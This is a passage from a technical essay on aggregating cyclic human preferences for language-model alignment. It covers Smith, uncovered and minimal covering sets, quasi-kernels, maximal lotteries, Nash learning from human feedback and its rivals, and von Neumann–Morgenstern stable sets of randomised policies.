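On the three-step cycle, each of these rules either accepts any single policy or returns all three, and the two kinds of answer carry the same information. {A}, {B} and {C} all qualify because the cycle is symmetric. A developer who releases A because {A} qualifies has chosen arbitrarily, and two thirds of annotators would still prefer C. The answer {A, B, C} makes it clearer that the comparisons haven't settled the choice. The developer then needs another criterion, such as cost, or can show users a response from each policy. In a larger pool, both kinds of answer are more informative because they separate the top components from everything below them.

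The Smith set has a stricter condition than the Schwartz set, since every member must beat every outsider. Under bare majority without ties, both sets are {A, B, C, D} in the five-policy pool, as the two are always equal in that case. If a policy instead needs a win rate of 0.6 to beat another, the Smith set grows to the whole pool, because B, C and D each have a win rate of only 0.55 against E.

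### Direct wins over outsiders

As the previous section explained, a developer who shows users a response from every policy in the set doesn't need internal stability. But each policy outside the set should lose directly to some policy in it, rather than only through a chain of defeats.

One policy covers another if it dominates both that policy and everything that policy dominates. The uncovered set contains every policy that no other policy covers. Covering is transitive, so in a finite pool every policy outside the uncovered set is covered, and therefore directly dominated, by a policy inside it. In the three-step cycle, no policy covers another, so the uncovered set is {A, B, C}. In the five-policy pool at 0.6, A covers E because A dominates E and E dominates nothing. The other four policies are uncovered.

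The uncovered set also excludes J in the example with H and J. If every annotator prefers H to J and has a transitive ranking, H does at least as well as J against every other policy, so H covers J at any threshold below one.

A socially stable set also requires every outsider to be directly dominated by at least one member, but it allows one member to dominate another if a chain of dominance within the set leads back from the second to the first. The three-step cycle has one such set, {A, B, C}. The five-policy pool has three: the two stable sets and {A, B, C, D}. To find one in any finite pool, we can add all the top components to the set, remove them and everything they directly dominate from the pool, and repeat with what is left. This is similar to the earlier procedure for pools without cycles, except that we keep each top component whole.

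### Quasi-kernels

A quasi-kernel keeps internal stability in its original form and relaxes external stability by one step. No member dominates another, and a chain of at most two steps leads from some member to each outsider. Erdős and Soukup (2007), in *Quasi-Kernels and Quasi-Sinks in Infinite Graphs*, credit Václav Chvátal and László Lovász with the theorem that every finite directed graph has one. The proof also gives a simple way to find it:

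1. Pick any policy v, and set aside v and everything it dominates.
2. Find a quasi-kernel Q of the remaining policies by the same method. If none remain, Q is empty.
3. If some member of Q dominates v, then Q is a quasi-kernel of the whole pool, because it reaches v in one step and everything v dominates in two.
4. Otherwise, add v to Q. No member of Q dominates v, and v dominates no member of Q because we set aside everything it dominates.

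In the three-step cycle, A reaches B in one step and C in two, so {A} is a quasi-kernel, and so are {B} and {C}. In the five-policy pool, we can start with B and set aside B and C. Among the remaining policies A, D and E, D dominates A and A dominates E, so {D} is a quasi-kernel of those three. D does not dominate B, so we add B and get {B, D}. This is smaller than the stable set {B, D, E} because it omits E, the weakest policy in the pool, which D reaches in two steps through A. The pool's other quasi-kernels are its two stable sets.

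If each case has a transitive ranking, the formula for chains guarantees that in a chain of two wins at threshold t, the first policy beats the last with a win rate above 2t − 1. This bound is at least one half when t is at least 3/4, so at a threshold of 3/4 every policy outside a quasi-kernel loses to some member by majority.

The earlier pool with five rotated rankings, for example, has no stable set at a threshold of 3/4, but {A, C} is a quasi-kernel. A beats B with a win rate of 4/5, and C beats D with 4/5 and E with 3/5. By contrast, the generalised stable set {A} leaves out E, which beats A with a win rate of 4/5.

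A quasi-kernel at a win-rate threshold of 3/4 is probably the closest substitute for a stable set, but it narrows the choice only if enough pairs have win rates that high. In the five-policy pool, no win rate is above 0.66, so the only quasi-kernel contains all five policies.

Here is how the sets compare:

| Set | Three-step cycle | Five policies at 0.6 | Can members dominate each other? | Can an outsider dominate a member? | How each outsider loses |
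|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | none | {A, C} or {B, D, E} | no | yes | directly |
| Generalised stable | any one policy | {A}, {B}, {C} or {D} | no | yes | through a chain |
| Extended stable | any one policy | {A}, {B}, {C} or {D} | no | yes | through a chain |
| w-stable | any one policy | {A}, {B}, {C} or {D} | no | yes | may not lose |
| m-stable | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D} | yes | no | may not lose |
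| Schwartz | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D} | yes | no | through a chain |
| Smith, with dominance at 0.6 | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D, E} | yes | no | directly, to every member |
| Uncovered | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C, D} | yes | yes | directly |
| Socially stable | {A, B, C} | {A, C}, {B, D, E} or {A, B, C, D} | yes | yes | directly |
| Quasi-kernel | any one policy | {A, C}, {B, D} or {B, D, E} | no | yes | in one or two steps |

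### Testing each outsider against the whole set

Brandt developed a family of replacements for tournaments, where only a Condorcet winner can form a stable set. Suppose we already have a rule that picks a subset of any pool. A set X is stable with respect to that rule if it passes two tests:

- Internal: applied to X alone, the rule keeps every member.
- External: applied to X plus any one outsider, the rule rejects the outsider.

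If the rule is the core, these are exactly von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The core includes all of X when no member dominates another, and it excludes any outsider that a member dominates. But the core of a cycle is empty, so the internal condition is hard to meet. Brandt replaces the core with rules that always select at least one option.

The minimal covering set, which Bhaskar Dutta introduced in 1988, is the smallest set that passes both tests when the uncovered set is the rule. In the five-policy pool at a threshold of 0.5, where there is no stable set, the minimal covering set is {A, B, D}. These three form a cycle, so none of them covers another. If we add C, B covers it, because B beats C and also beats D, the only one of the three that C beats. If we add E, all three members beat it.

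A more permissive rule rejects a policy only if it loses to every other policy. The smallest set this rule produces is the Smith set, {A, B, C, D}. C stays in this time because it beats D.

Without the requirement that the set be as small as possible, more than one set can pass the tests. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (Brandt, Seedig and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three alternatives and a rule that picks the winner from any pair but keeps everything when all three are present. If a beats both b and c, the sets {a} and {a, b, c} both pass, and only the minimality requirement selects {a}.

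The minimal covering set also has an advantage over the uncovered set when a developer retires rejected models, because removing a policy outside the minimal covering set never changes it. Suppose there are five policies, where 1 beats 2, 4 and 5; 2 beats 3 and 4; 3 beats 1 and 5; 4 beats 3 and 5; and 5 beats 2. Policy 1 covers 5, and the uncovered set is {1, 2, 3, 4}. If the developer deletes 5, policy 4 loses one of its two wins and 2 now covers it, so the uncovered set shrinks to {1, 2, 3}. The minimal covering set is {1, 2, 3} before and after the deletion.

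Brandt and Seedig's group also studied the bipartisan set. It comes from a game in which two players each pick a policy, and the player whose policy the majority prefers scores a point. The set contains the policies that have positive probability in the unique optimal random strategy. Brandt and colleagues prove that no other tournament rule with this independence from rejected alternatives is more selective. In the five-policy pool, the bipartisan set is again {A, B, D}. It depends only on which policy wins each pair, while the maximal lotteries that Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues recommend for training in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) also depend on the margins.

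More elaborate rules can fail in ways that are hard to detect. The tournament equilibrium set seemed to have the same independence property, but for more than two decades nobody could prove or disprove it. Mathematicians then showed that counterexamples exist with about 10¹³⁶ alternatives, and Brandt and colleagues later found one with 24, a realistic number of models.

In the three-step cycle, the policies are symmetric, so any rule that uses only the relation and returns a single set has to keep all three.

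### How selective the sets are

The most permissive of these sets can be useless in large pools. Berchenko and Liu (2026), in *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set Under Impartial Culture*, considered a fixed panel of 2ℓ − 1 annotators, with ℓ at least 2, who each rank n responses in an independent random order. They proved that the Smith set contains every response with a probability of

1 − Θ(n^(−(ℓ−1)/ℓ)).

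Here Θ means that the shortfall from one stays within constant factors of the expression in brackets. The shortfall shrinks as 1/√n with three annotators and as n^(−2/3) with five, and the rate approaches 1/n as the panel grows. The theorem settles a conjecture of Liu and colleagues, whose work on reward functions also assumed a small panel and many responses. A 1981 result had already shown that the probability tends to one when the number of voters is large.

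When the Smith set leaves out any responses, usually one response beats all the others or one loses to all the others. The two cases are equally likely, because reversing every ranking turns one into the other. For three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet winner is about 2.78/√n, or 9 per cent for 1,000 responses. The Smith set then contains all 1,000 more than 80 per cent of the time. Intermediate sizes are much rarer. The probability of any fixed size s of three or more is of order n^(−s(ℓ−1)/ℓ), and the probability that the set contains half the pool falls exponentially with n. So in this model the Smith set is almost never a useful shortlist for a developer.

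The uncovered set and the minimal covering set lie inside the Smith set and may be smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

Real annotators should produce smaller Smith sets, because their rankings are correlated. If everyone agrees that 10 responses are better than the other 990, each of the 10 beats each of the 990, and the Smith set lies within the top 10 however the annotators rank those 10. Berchenko and Liu use a model called impartial culture, in which rankings are random, and this rules out that kind of agreement. They cite a 2003 paper titled "The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles". Their theorem is therefore better read as a warning about pools of near-equal responses than as a forecast for typical data.

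The size of the Smith set also matters for training. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, for any win rates, some way of sampling the comparisons makes training give every response in the Smith set a higher probability than any response outside it. This guarantees nothing if the Smith set contains every response. If there is a Condorcet winner, a developer would still have to know it in advance to use the sampling scheme in the proof, because that scheme compares responses almost exclusively with the winner.

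Smaller sets are more sensitive to errors in the win rates. Suppose again that the five-policy win rates come from 4,000 comparisons per pair, which gives intervals of about 0.027 to either side. Under bare majority, two pairs are then unresolved: A beats C with a win rate of 0.52, and B beats D with 0.51. The uncovered set depends on how they turn out:

| | B beats D | D beats B |
|---|---|---|
| A beats C | {A, B, D} | {A, C, D} |
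| C beats A | {A, B, C} | {B, C, D} |

Each of the four top policies is excluded in one of the four cases, so we can safely conclude only that E does not belong. The Smith set is {A, B, C, D} in every case.

Alqithami gives two tests that find such conclusions without listing all the cases. A policy x certainly belongs to the uncovered set if, for every rival y, x has a confirmed win over y or over some policy that has a confirmed win over y. Policy x certainly does not belong if some policy u has a confirmed win over x and, for every other policy w, either w has a confirmed win over x or u has a confirmed win over w. Here the second test excludes E, and no policy passes the first.

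### Finding the sets from comparisons

Machine-learning researchers faced the same problem in work on dueling bandits, which began around 2009. A dueling-bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses two options, observes which one wins, and tries to find the best option in as few comparisons as possible. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018) explain in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* that such algorithms are usually scored by how far each chosen option falls short of the best one. When preferences are cyclic, it is unclear which option is best.

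In 2016 Ramamohan, Rajkumar and Agarwal changed the goal to finding a set, such as the Smith set or the uncovered set. Choosing comparisons one at a time suits this goal well, because once E has clearly lost to the other four policies, a developer can stop paying for comparisons with it and spend the money on the close pairs.

Alqithami's *Soft Tournament Equilibrium* instead uses a fixed collection of comparisons and trains a neural network to predict the set. Membership normally changes abruptly when a win rate crosses one half, which is unsuitable for gradient descent, so Alqithami replaces each yes-or-no step in the definitions with a smooth approximation. The network predicts win rates, the smooth formulas turn them into membership scores, and training adjusts the predictions so that the scores match the known sets.

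The main experiment on the uncovered set used twelve independently generated collections of synthetic tournaments. The networks trained on pools of 12 candidates, with some comparisons missing and some tied, and then had to find the uncovered set in pools of 24. Each system had 220 seconds for training and selection. The main results cover only pools where the true set had several members but not all of them. Alqithami measured overlap with the F1 score, which is twice the number of shared members divided by the combined size of the two sets:

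| System | F1 at 24 candidates | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft Tournament Equilibrium | 0.6676 | 1.16% |
| Direct prediction, ordinary network | 0.6327 | 2.02% |
| Direct prediction, relational network | 0.6292 | 2.53% |

The gain in overlap is modest but appeared in all twelve collections. However, the method found exactly the right set only about once in 86 attempts, less often than either alternative. With 48 candidates, it selected 26 on average when the true set had 13. An earlier comparison with the same time budget selected members by their smooth scores instead of computing the set from the predicted win rates. It found no advantage.

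Overlap is enough for a shortlist that will go through further tests, but the guarantees in the table of fallbacks can fail if even one member is missing.

Alqithami also tried to recover uncovered sets from 36 collections of human rankings, using 10 per cent of the records in each and testing on sources that the networks had not seen in training. Simple counting did as well as learning, with an F1 score of 0.8742 for a method that adds half a win to each side of every pair and then averages over plausible relations, compared with 0.8704 and 0.8366 for two learned versions. Taking the majority relation from the raw counts gave the exact set most often, 79.5 per cent of the time.

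In 33 of the 36 collections, the uncovered set had a single member, so there was a Condorcet winner. The other three uncovered sets had three members each, and none contained every candidate. On those three collections, the counting method scored 0.84 and the learned versions scored 0.67 and 0.65. However, three cases from two sources are too few to show which method a developer should use when people's preferences are cyclic.

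## What changes when randomised policies are allowed

The fallbacks above all choose from a fixed list of candidates. A developer can also add random mixtures to the list, such as a policy that answers as A half the time and as C the other half. Under bare majority, some mixture of a finite pool is always unbeaten, even when every original candidate loses to another. Stable sets of mixtures also always exist, but there are usually infinitely many.

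### Maximal lotteries

Mixtures are easier to compare by margins than by win rates. The margin of candidate i over candidate j is

M(i, j) = P(i, j) − P(j, i) = 2P(i, j) − 1,

so a win rate of 0.64 is a margin of 0.28, and a tie is a margin of zero. A mixture x gives each candidate i a probability xᵢ. Its expected margin over another mixture y is

xᵀMy = the sum of xᵢ M(i, j) yⱼ over all i and j,

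and x dominates y when this number is positive.

A maximal lottery is a mixture p with pᵀMy ≥ 0 for every mixture y. This means no mixture dominates p, so the maximal lotteries are exactly the core of the enlarged pool. To check that p is maximal, we only need to compare it with each single candidate, because its margin over a mixture is a weighted average of its margins over the candidates in that mixture. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* credits the idea to Germain Kreweras and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn. Researchers on dueling bandits rediscovered it as the "von Neumann winner", which is different from a von Neumann–Morgenstern stable set.

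Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that a maximal lottery exists when there are finitely many candidates. In a game where two players each choose a mixture, let each player's score be their mixture's win rate against the other's. The best scores the two players can guarantee themselves add up to one, by the theorem. Both players have the same options, so each can guarantee one half. A mixture that guarantees one half is a maximal lottery. If both players choose a maximal lottery, neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium.

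In a three-step cycle, the maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. When all three margins are equal, each candidate gets one third. For larger pools, a developer can find a maximal lottery in polynomial time by linear programming.

The five-policy pool has no stable set at a threshold of 0.5, but it has a maximal lottery. A, C and D form a cycle in which A beats C by 0.04, C beats D by 0.32, and D beats A by 0.24. The formula gives A a probability of 8/15, C 6/15 and D 1/15. This mixture ties with A, C and D, and has win rates of 0.52 against B and 0.60 against E. Its worst win rate is therefore 0.5, slightly better than that of an even draw between A and C. The pool's bipartisan set was {A, B, D}, so using the margins replaces B with C.

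Most pools have only one maximal lottery. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) notes that such a symmetric game has a unique equilibrium whenever all payoffs between different options are odd whole numbers. This covers any panel with an odd number of annotators who each give a strict ranking, because the difference between two vote counts is then always odd. *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2016) traces this line of results to Fisher and Ryan, who proved uniqueness in 1992 for games that record only which candidate wins each pair.

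Near-copies of a response are still a problem. According to the survey, exact copies leave the lottery essentially unchanged, but approximate copies can alter it however close they are. For example, suppose A beats B with a win rate of 50.1 per cent, so the lottery always picks A. The developer then adds A′, a near-copy of A that beats A with 50.1 per cent but loses to B with 49.9 per cent. The three form a cycle with equal margins, and B's probability jumps from zero to one third. The change hardly matters in terms of win rates, but users would see quite different answers.

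### When the solution mixes

Liu and colleagues prove that, if no two responses are tied, a deterministic solution exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, which is then the only solution. A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every other mixture, so no other mixture can be maximal. Conversely, a deterministic solution never loses to another response, so without ties it must beat every other response.

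A solution that mixes must use at least three responses. If it used only two, one of them would beat the other, and always giving the better one would beat the mixture. The solution uses only members of the Smith set, though it may leave some out. In the five-policy pool, for example, B belongs to the Smith set but gets no probability.

Cycles among weaker responses therefore don't cause mixing. Under the Luce model, Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows, so the probability that the solution mixes approaches one. Liu and colleagues show that this remains true if some annotators have arbitrary rankings, provided more than half still follow the model. They present mixing as good for minorities because a mixed policy can give more than one answer.

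But the probabilities in the mixture need not reflect how many people rank each response first. Suppose 40 per cent of annotators rank three responses ABC, 35 per cent rank them BCA and 25 per cent rank them CAB. A beats B with a win rate of 0.65, B beats C with 0.75, and C beats A with 0.60. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. C therefore appears more often than B, although fewer people rank C first.

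### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. Munos and colleagues first train a preference model that predicts the win rate between any two responses to a prompt. They then look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate:

π* = the policy π that maximises the minimum, over all rivals π′, of P(π, π′).

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that for a finite set of responses the solution is the maximal lottery, if a tie counts as half a win for each response. The same holds when people are forced to choose, if those who see no difference choose at random.

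Nash learning has a stronger target than the best mixture of existing models. It can find a separate lottery for each prompt, whereas a mixture uses the same probabilities for every prompt. A policy trained this way could therefore beat the maximal lottery over a pool of whole models.

In practice the objective also includes a penalty for leaving a reference model μ, usually the model before this stage of training. The penalised preference is

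P(π, π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and τ sets the weight of the penalty. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it. The preference model is more accurate on responses like those it was trained on, and the developer may already know that the reference model is safe. The penalty also guarantees a unique equilibrium, which gives each response a probability proportional to

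μ(y) exp(P(y, π*)/τ).

The equilibrium policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference model can produce, including responses that lose to every other response. In the earlier example where 55 per cent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, suppose the reference model produces each response half the time. The equilibrium policy then produces y₁ about 73 per cent of the time with τ = 0.05, and about 99 per cent of the time with τ = 0.01. The penalty may therefore make a deployed policy vary its answers even when there is a Condorcet winner.

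Finding the equilibrium by simple self-play is difficult. A model that keeps learning to beat its current self can go from rock to paper to scissors and back. For many algorithms only the average of all past policies is sure to converge, and storing many versions of a large language model is expensive. Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm called Nash-MD, which repeats three steps:

1. Blend the current policy with the reference model by taking a weighted geometric average of their probabilities.
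2. Estimate the win rate of each response against this blend.
3. Start from the blend and increase the probability of responses with high win rates.

The policy itself now converges, and after T rounds its KL distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. With τ = 0.01, the bound falls to 0.1 only after about 800,000 rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the algorithm can adjust the probability of each response separately, which training a neural network only approximates.

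### Experiments with Nash learning

Munos and colleagues tested a version of Nash-MD on text summarisation, with the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. They compared 14 models, including the starting model, a model trained by RLHF and several variants of Nash learning. The variant that gave the reference model a weight of 0.125 in the blend beat the RLHF model with a win rate of 59.8 per cent. They warn that the comparison was not meant to show either approach is superior, because the two use different learned preference models and they did not fully tune each method.

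Their results also show that this variant beat all 13 other models, with a win rate of 53 per cent against the closest. It was therefore a Condorcet winner, so the only stable set under bare majority contained just that model. A method designed for cyclic preferences can still produce a pool of models with a Condorcet winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues ran a cleaner test of cyclic preferences. They trained Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 simulated comparisons among red, green and blue. When the simulated people had the three rotated rankings, the model trained with a Nash-type self-play method named each colour about 33 per cent of the time. The model trained with RLHF settled on one colour, and the choice was arbitrary because the three are symmetric.

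In a second experiment, two fifths of the simulated people ranked the colours red, green, blue, and three fifths ranked them blue, red, green. The Nash-type method chose blue, the Condorcet winner, while RLHF chose red. The survey attributes RLHF's choice to Bradley–Terry training, which, with unlimited data and an unrestricted reward function, ranks responses by their average win rate. Red has the highest. When the researchers removed green, RLHF switched to blue.

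These experiments confirm the theory on one prompt with three possible answers. They don't show how much the theory matters for ordinary prompts, where cycles may be weaker and the set of possible responses is enormous.

Munos and colleagues also argue that Nash learning is less sensitive to small changes in the population. They imagine three types of people, each of whom cares about only one pair of responses. The first type prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. If the types make up 32, 34 and 34 per cent of the population, a reward model gives y₁ the top score. If the first type grows to 35 per cent and the others shrink to 32.5 per cent each, y₂ gets the top score instead. The Nash solution's probabilities for y₁, y₂ and y₃ only change from 34, 34 and 32 per cent to 32.5, 32.5 and 35 per cent.

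There is also a welfare argument for maximal lotteries. Suppose each annotator assigns a hidden value to every response and makes noisier choices when two values are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model. According to the survey, a maximal lottery then has the best worst-case guarantee on average value, up to lower-order terms, of any rule that uses only anonymous pairwise comparisons. A similar guarantee holds with the penalty if we compare the result only with policies that stay at least as close to the reference model.

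### Rival methods

A maximal lottery is inconvenient when users expect consistent answers. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, propose a game in which a Leader gives a response and a Follower then tries to give a better one. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, because the Follower sees the actual response before replying. Without a penalty, the Leader can therefore always give the response with the best worst-case win rate.

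If the five policies are the possible moves, the Leader picks A and the Follower replies with D. With the 40, 35 and 25 per cent split, the Leader also picks A. The Leader's answer is consistent, but A still loses to C 60 per cent of the time.

Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with each method and scored the results using a preference model based on human annotations. The Leader roughly tied with a Nash-MD model, winning 50.3 per cent of the time. The Follower won 59.4 per cent of the time against the Nash-MD model and 60.5 per cent against the Leader.

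The Follower had the advantage of reading a first answer before writing its own, but a second attempt alone was not enough. When asked to improve its own answers, the Nash-MD model produced new versions that won only 49.3 per cent of the time. Training a model specifically to revise answers therefore seems to help, whether or not preferences are cyclic.

They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2.0, the Follower scored 44.6 per cent and the Leader 35.0 per cent. A model trained from the same starting point with direct preference optimisation, a common method that needs no separate reward model, scored 33.4 per cent. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, the Follower scored 61.9 per cent, below the Leader's 71.7 per cent. This experiment did not include a Nash model, so it provides little evidence about which game is the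 better target.

The Follower can also help a user find a favourite response. In the symmetric three-step cycle, two draws from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 56 per cent of the time, and three draws include it 70 per cent of the time. The Leader's answer and one Follower reply include it 67 per cent of the time, and with a second reply they always do, because each reply moves one step around the cycle. Any system that never repeats a response would do equally well here.

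Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, drop the game altogether. Their method starts with a response x from the reference model and draws the next response y with probability proportional to

μ(y) exp(U(x, y)),

where U(x, y) is larger when people prefer y to x. Repeating this step produces a Markov chain, a random process in which each draw depends only on the one before. The method aims for the chain's long-run distribution. If a reward function describes the preferences exactly, the chain, penalised Nash learning and RLHF all have the same solution.

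Koriyama and Liang prove that when preferences are only slightly cyclic, the chain and Nash learning make the same correction to the RLHF solution, apart from smaller terms. In a natural version of each algorithm, the first step approximately reproduces RLHF and the second includes the main correction for cycles. Their simulation with 20 responses closely matched this prediction, but they did not train a language model. Since the evidence for large cycles between whole models is weak, the choice among these methods may often matter less than the quality of the preference model.

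*Adaptive Preference Aggregation* (Heymann, 2025) builds on a procedure by Brandl and Brandt that reaches a maximal lottery without computing any win rates. The procedure uses an urn of balls, each labelled with a response. In each of many rounds, two balls are drawn, a random person picks which of the two responses they prefer, and the losing ball is relabelled to match the winner. Occasionally, a ball is relabelled at random. Under some technical conditions, the average proportions in the urn approach a maximal lottery. Heymann adapts the procedure so that the proportions can depend on what the system knows about the user, and tests it on generated data.

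None of these rivals is guaranteed to produce a maximal lottery, and any policy that is not a maximal lottery loses, by definition, to some mixture under bare majority. The Leader's answer and the Markov chain's long-run distribution lose in this way whenever they differ from a maximal lottery, as does Nash learning's solution when the penalty moves it away from one.

### Stable sets in rock-paper-scissors

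We now apply the definition of a stable set to the pool of all mixtures. Rock beats Scissors, Scissors beats Paper and Paper beats Rock, each with a win rate of 2/3. Because these preferences form a three-step cycle, no set of pure responses is stable.

The mixtures of the three responses form a triangle, with the pure responses at the corners and the uniform mixture in the centre. The line from Rock to the even mixture of Paper and Scissors, at the midpoint of the opposite side, contains every mixture that gives Paper and Scissors equal probability, including the uniform one.

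Rock ties with the half-Paper, half-Scissors mixture, because it loses to Paper as often as it beats Scissors. Every other point on the chord between them is a mixture of the two, so all points on the chord tie with one another and the chord is internally stable.

For external stability, consider any mixture off the chord, which must give Paper and Scissors different probabilities. If Scissors has the higher probability, Rock beats the mixture. If Paper has the higher probability, the half-Paper, half-Scissors mixture beats it, because its Scissors half beats Paper. For example, the half-Paper, half-Scissors mixture has a win rate of 7/12 against pure Paper. The whole chord is therefore a stable set.

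The same is true of every other chord through the centre. Each one divides the triangle into two parts, and each endpoint beats everything in a different part. A chord that misses the centre fails internal stability, because some of its points beat others. Allowing randomised policies takes the cycle from having no stable set to having infinitely many.

### The general case

A brief search found no published version of the general result, so it is worked out here. The closest title found was *The von Neumann-Morgenstern stable sets for the mixed extension of 2×2 games* (2014), on games between two players with two options each.

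Suppose first that some maximal lottery p has full support, meaning that it gives every candidate a positive probability. Then p ties with every candidate. Because p is maximal, its margin over each candidate is at least zero. The average of these margins, weighted by p, is p's margin over itself, which is zero. Since all the weights are positive, every margin must be zero.

We can write any mixture as p + u, where u lists the changes from p and its entries add up to zero. For two mixtures p + u and p + v, the expected margin is

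(p + u)ᵀM(p + v) = uᵀMv,

because p ties with everything and the other terms vanish. Only the deviations from p matter. Reversing the order of u and v reverses the sign, so uᵀMu = 0 for every u.

Let L be a linear subspace of deviations, a collection that contains all sums and multiples of its members. Call L neutral if uᵀMv = 0 for all u and v in it, and maximal if no larger neutral subspace contains it. The stable sets are exactly the slices of the form

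S = all mixtures p + u with u in L,

where L is a maximal neutral subspace. At least one such L exists, because we can start with zero and keep adding directions until no neutral extension is left.

First, we check that every such slice is stable.

- Internal stability: any two members tie, because L is neutral.
- External stability: take a mixture p + v outside the slice. Some u in L must have uᵀMv ≠ 0, since otherwise we could add v to L and get a larger neutral subspace. For a small enough ε > 0, both p + εu and p − εu are valid mixtures, because p gives every candidate a positive probability and so leaves room to move in either direction. Their margins over p + v are εuᵀMv and −εuᵀMv. One of these is positive, so a member of the slice dominates p + v.

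Next, we check that there are no other stable sets. Let S be any stable set, and let L be the smallest subspace that contains the deviations of its members from p. By internal stability, all members of S tie, so L is neutral. No member of S dominates any mixture p + u with u in L, so by external stability, S contains all of these mixtures. If L were not maximal, a small step from p in a new neutral direction would give a mixture outside S that no member of S dominates, contradicting external stability.

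With three candidates in a cycle, the deviations form a plane. The maximal neutral subspaces are lines, because every single direction is neutral but the whole plane is not. These lines give the chords through p, whether or not the three margins are equal.

### Candidates outside the maximal lottery

Often p excludes some candidates. The argument still works if p strictly beats each of them, a condition game theorists call quasi-strict equilibrium. *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013) states this property for games where the payoffs depend only on who wins each pair. For general margins, a theorem Albert Tucker published in 1956 guarantees that at least one maximal lottery has this property.

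Nothing dominates p, so every stable set contains p. Since p beats any mixture that gives some probability to an excluded candidate, no such mixture can belong to a stable set, and each is already dominated by a member of the set. We can therefore find the stable sets using only the candidates in p. Every finite pool has a stable set of mixtures under bare majority.

In the five-policy pool, p mixes A, C and D. The stable sets are the chords through p in the triangle with corners A, C and D. One chord runs from A to a mixture of C and D that uses C six times as often as D. No stable set includes a mixture that uses B or E.

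The four-step cycle with tied diagonals shows what happens when there are several maximal lotteries. Its two stable sets were {A, C} and {B, D}. Once we allow mixtures, {A, C} grows into the triangle of all mixtures that give B and D equal probability, with corners A, C and the even mixture of B and D. A beats any mixture that gives B more probability than D, and C beats any mixture that gives D more probability than B. The set {B, D} grows into a triangle in the same way, and there are infinitely many other stable sets between them.

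If p is the only maximal lottery, it is also the only policy that belongs to every stable set. Suppose another mixture p + v belonged to all of them. For any deviation u among the candidates in p, some maximal neutral subspace contains u. That subspace would also contain v, so uᵀMv = 0 for every such u. A mixture close enough to p on the line from p to p + v would then still tie with every candidate in p and beat the others, which would make it a second maximal lottery.

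### What randomising gains

Randomising ensures that a stable set exists, but it makes choosing a policy harder. If p is unique and puts weight on more than one candidate, every mixture of the candidates in p belongs to some stable set, because the direction from p to that mixture is neutral by itself and we can extend it to a maximal neutral subspace. Rock, Paper, Scissors and every mixture of them qualify. Requiring a policy to belong to some stable set therefore rules out only mixtures that include a candidate absent from p, and a developer can identify those from p alone.

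External stability is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because a policy in the stable set may beat an excluded mixture by only a tiny margin. A mixture just off the chord from Rock may give Scissors a probability only 0.01 higher than Paper. Rock then beats it with a win rate of 0.5017, which no realistic number of comparisons could distinguish from a tie.

A developer who can randomise has the simpler option of using p itself. It has a win rate of at least one half against every mixture of the pool, belongs to every stable set, and is the policy that unpenalised Nash learning already targets. Each other member of the stable set loses to some policy, although a developer might still want to use several of them to show users different responses.

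The penalty leaves only one stable set. Suppose x dominates y when its penalised preference over y, as defined above, is greater than one half. A rival's score against the equilibrium π* is its win rate minus a strictly convex penalty, plus a constant, so there is a single best reply. In equilibrium that reply is π* itself, which scores one half. Every other policy scores less, so π* dominates them all and {π*} is the only stable set. This holds for any τ above zero, but dominance here includes the penalty, so some policies may still beat π* on win rate alone.

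The derivation for raw win rates works only when the threshold is exactly one half. At any higher threshold, a small step from p gives too small a margin to dominate mixtures close to the slice. Mixtures close enough to p are then undominated, so any stable set must contain all of them, and a thin slice cannot be stable. The derivation also requires finitely many responses, because with infinitely many there may be no maximal lottery to start from.

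## Response spaces with no upper bound

A finite pool without cycles has exactly one stable set, and under bare majority every finite pool has a stable set of mixtures. Both guarantees can fail in an infinite pool. Suppose a language model can in principle write a response of any length, and annotators always prefer the longer of two responses. The annotators all agree and their preferences contain no cycles, but no stable set exists.

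### Longer is better

Suppose the pool contains one response of every length, measured in tokens (words or parts of words), and the longer of any two responses wins 100 per cent of the time. Then no stable set exists. A stable set cannot contain two responses, because the longer one dominates the shorter. It cannot contain only one, because that response does not dominate anything longer. It cannot be empty, because the empty set dominates nothing. Raising the win rate required for dominance makes no difference, since the longer response always wins.

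Logicians know this relation as Yablo's graph, after the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Imagine an endless list of sentences, each of which reads "Every later sentence is false". No sentence refers to itself, yet there is no consistent way to call each one true or false:

1. Suppose some sentence is true. Then every later sentence is false, including the next one.
2. But everything after that next sentence is also false, which makes it true. This is a contradiction, so no sentence can be true.
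3. If no sentence is true, then everything after the first sentence is false. That makes the first sentence true, which is another contradiction.

A sentence being true corresponds to a response being in the stable set. A response is in a stable set exactly when no response that dominates it is, just as each sentence is true exactly when no later sentence is. *Parity-safe digraphs with countably many ends are kernel-perfect* uses the same translation for any dominance relation, and calls a relation without a stable set a paradox.

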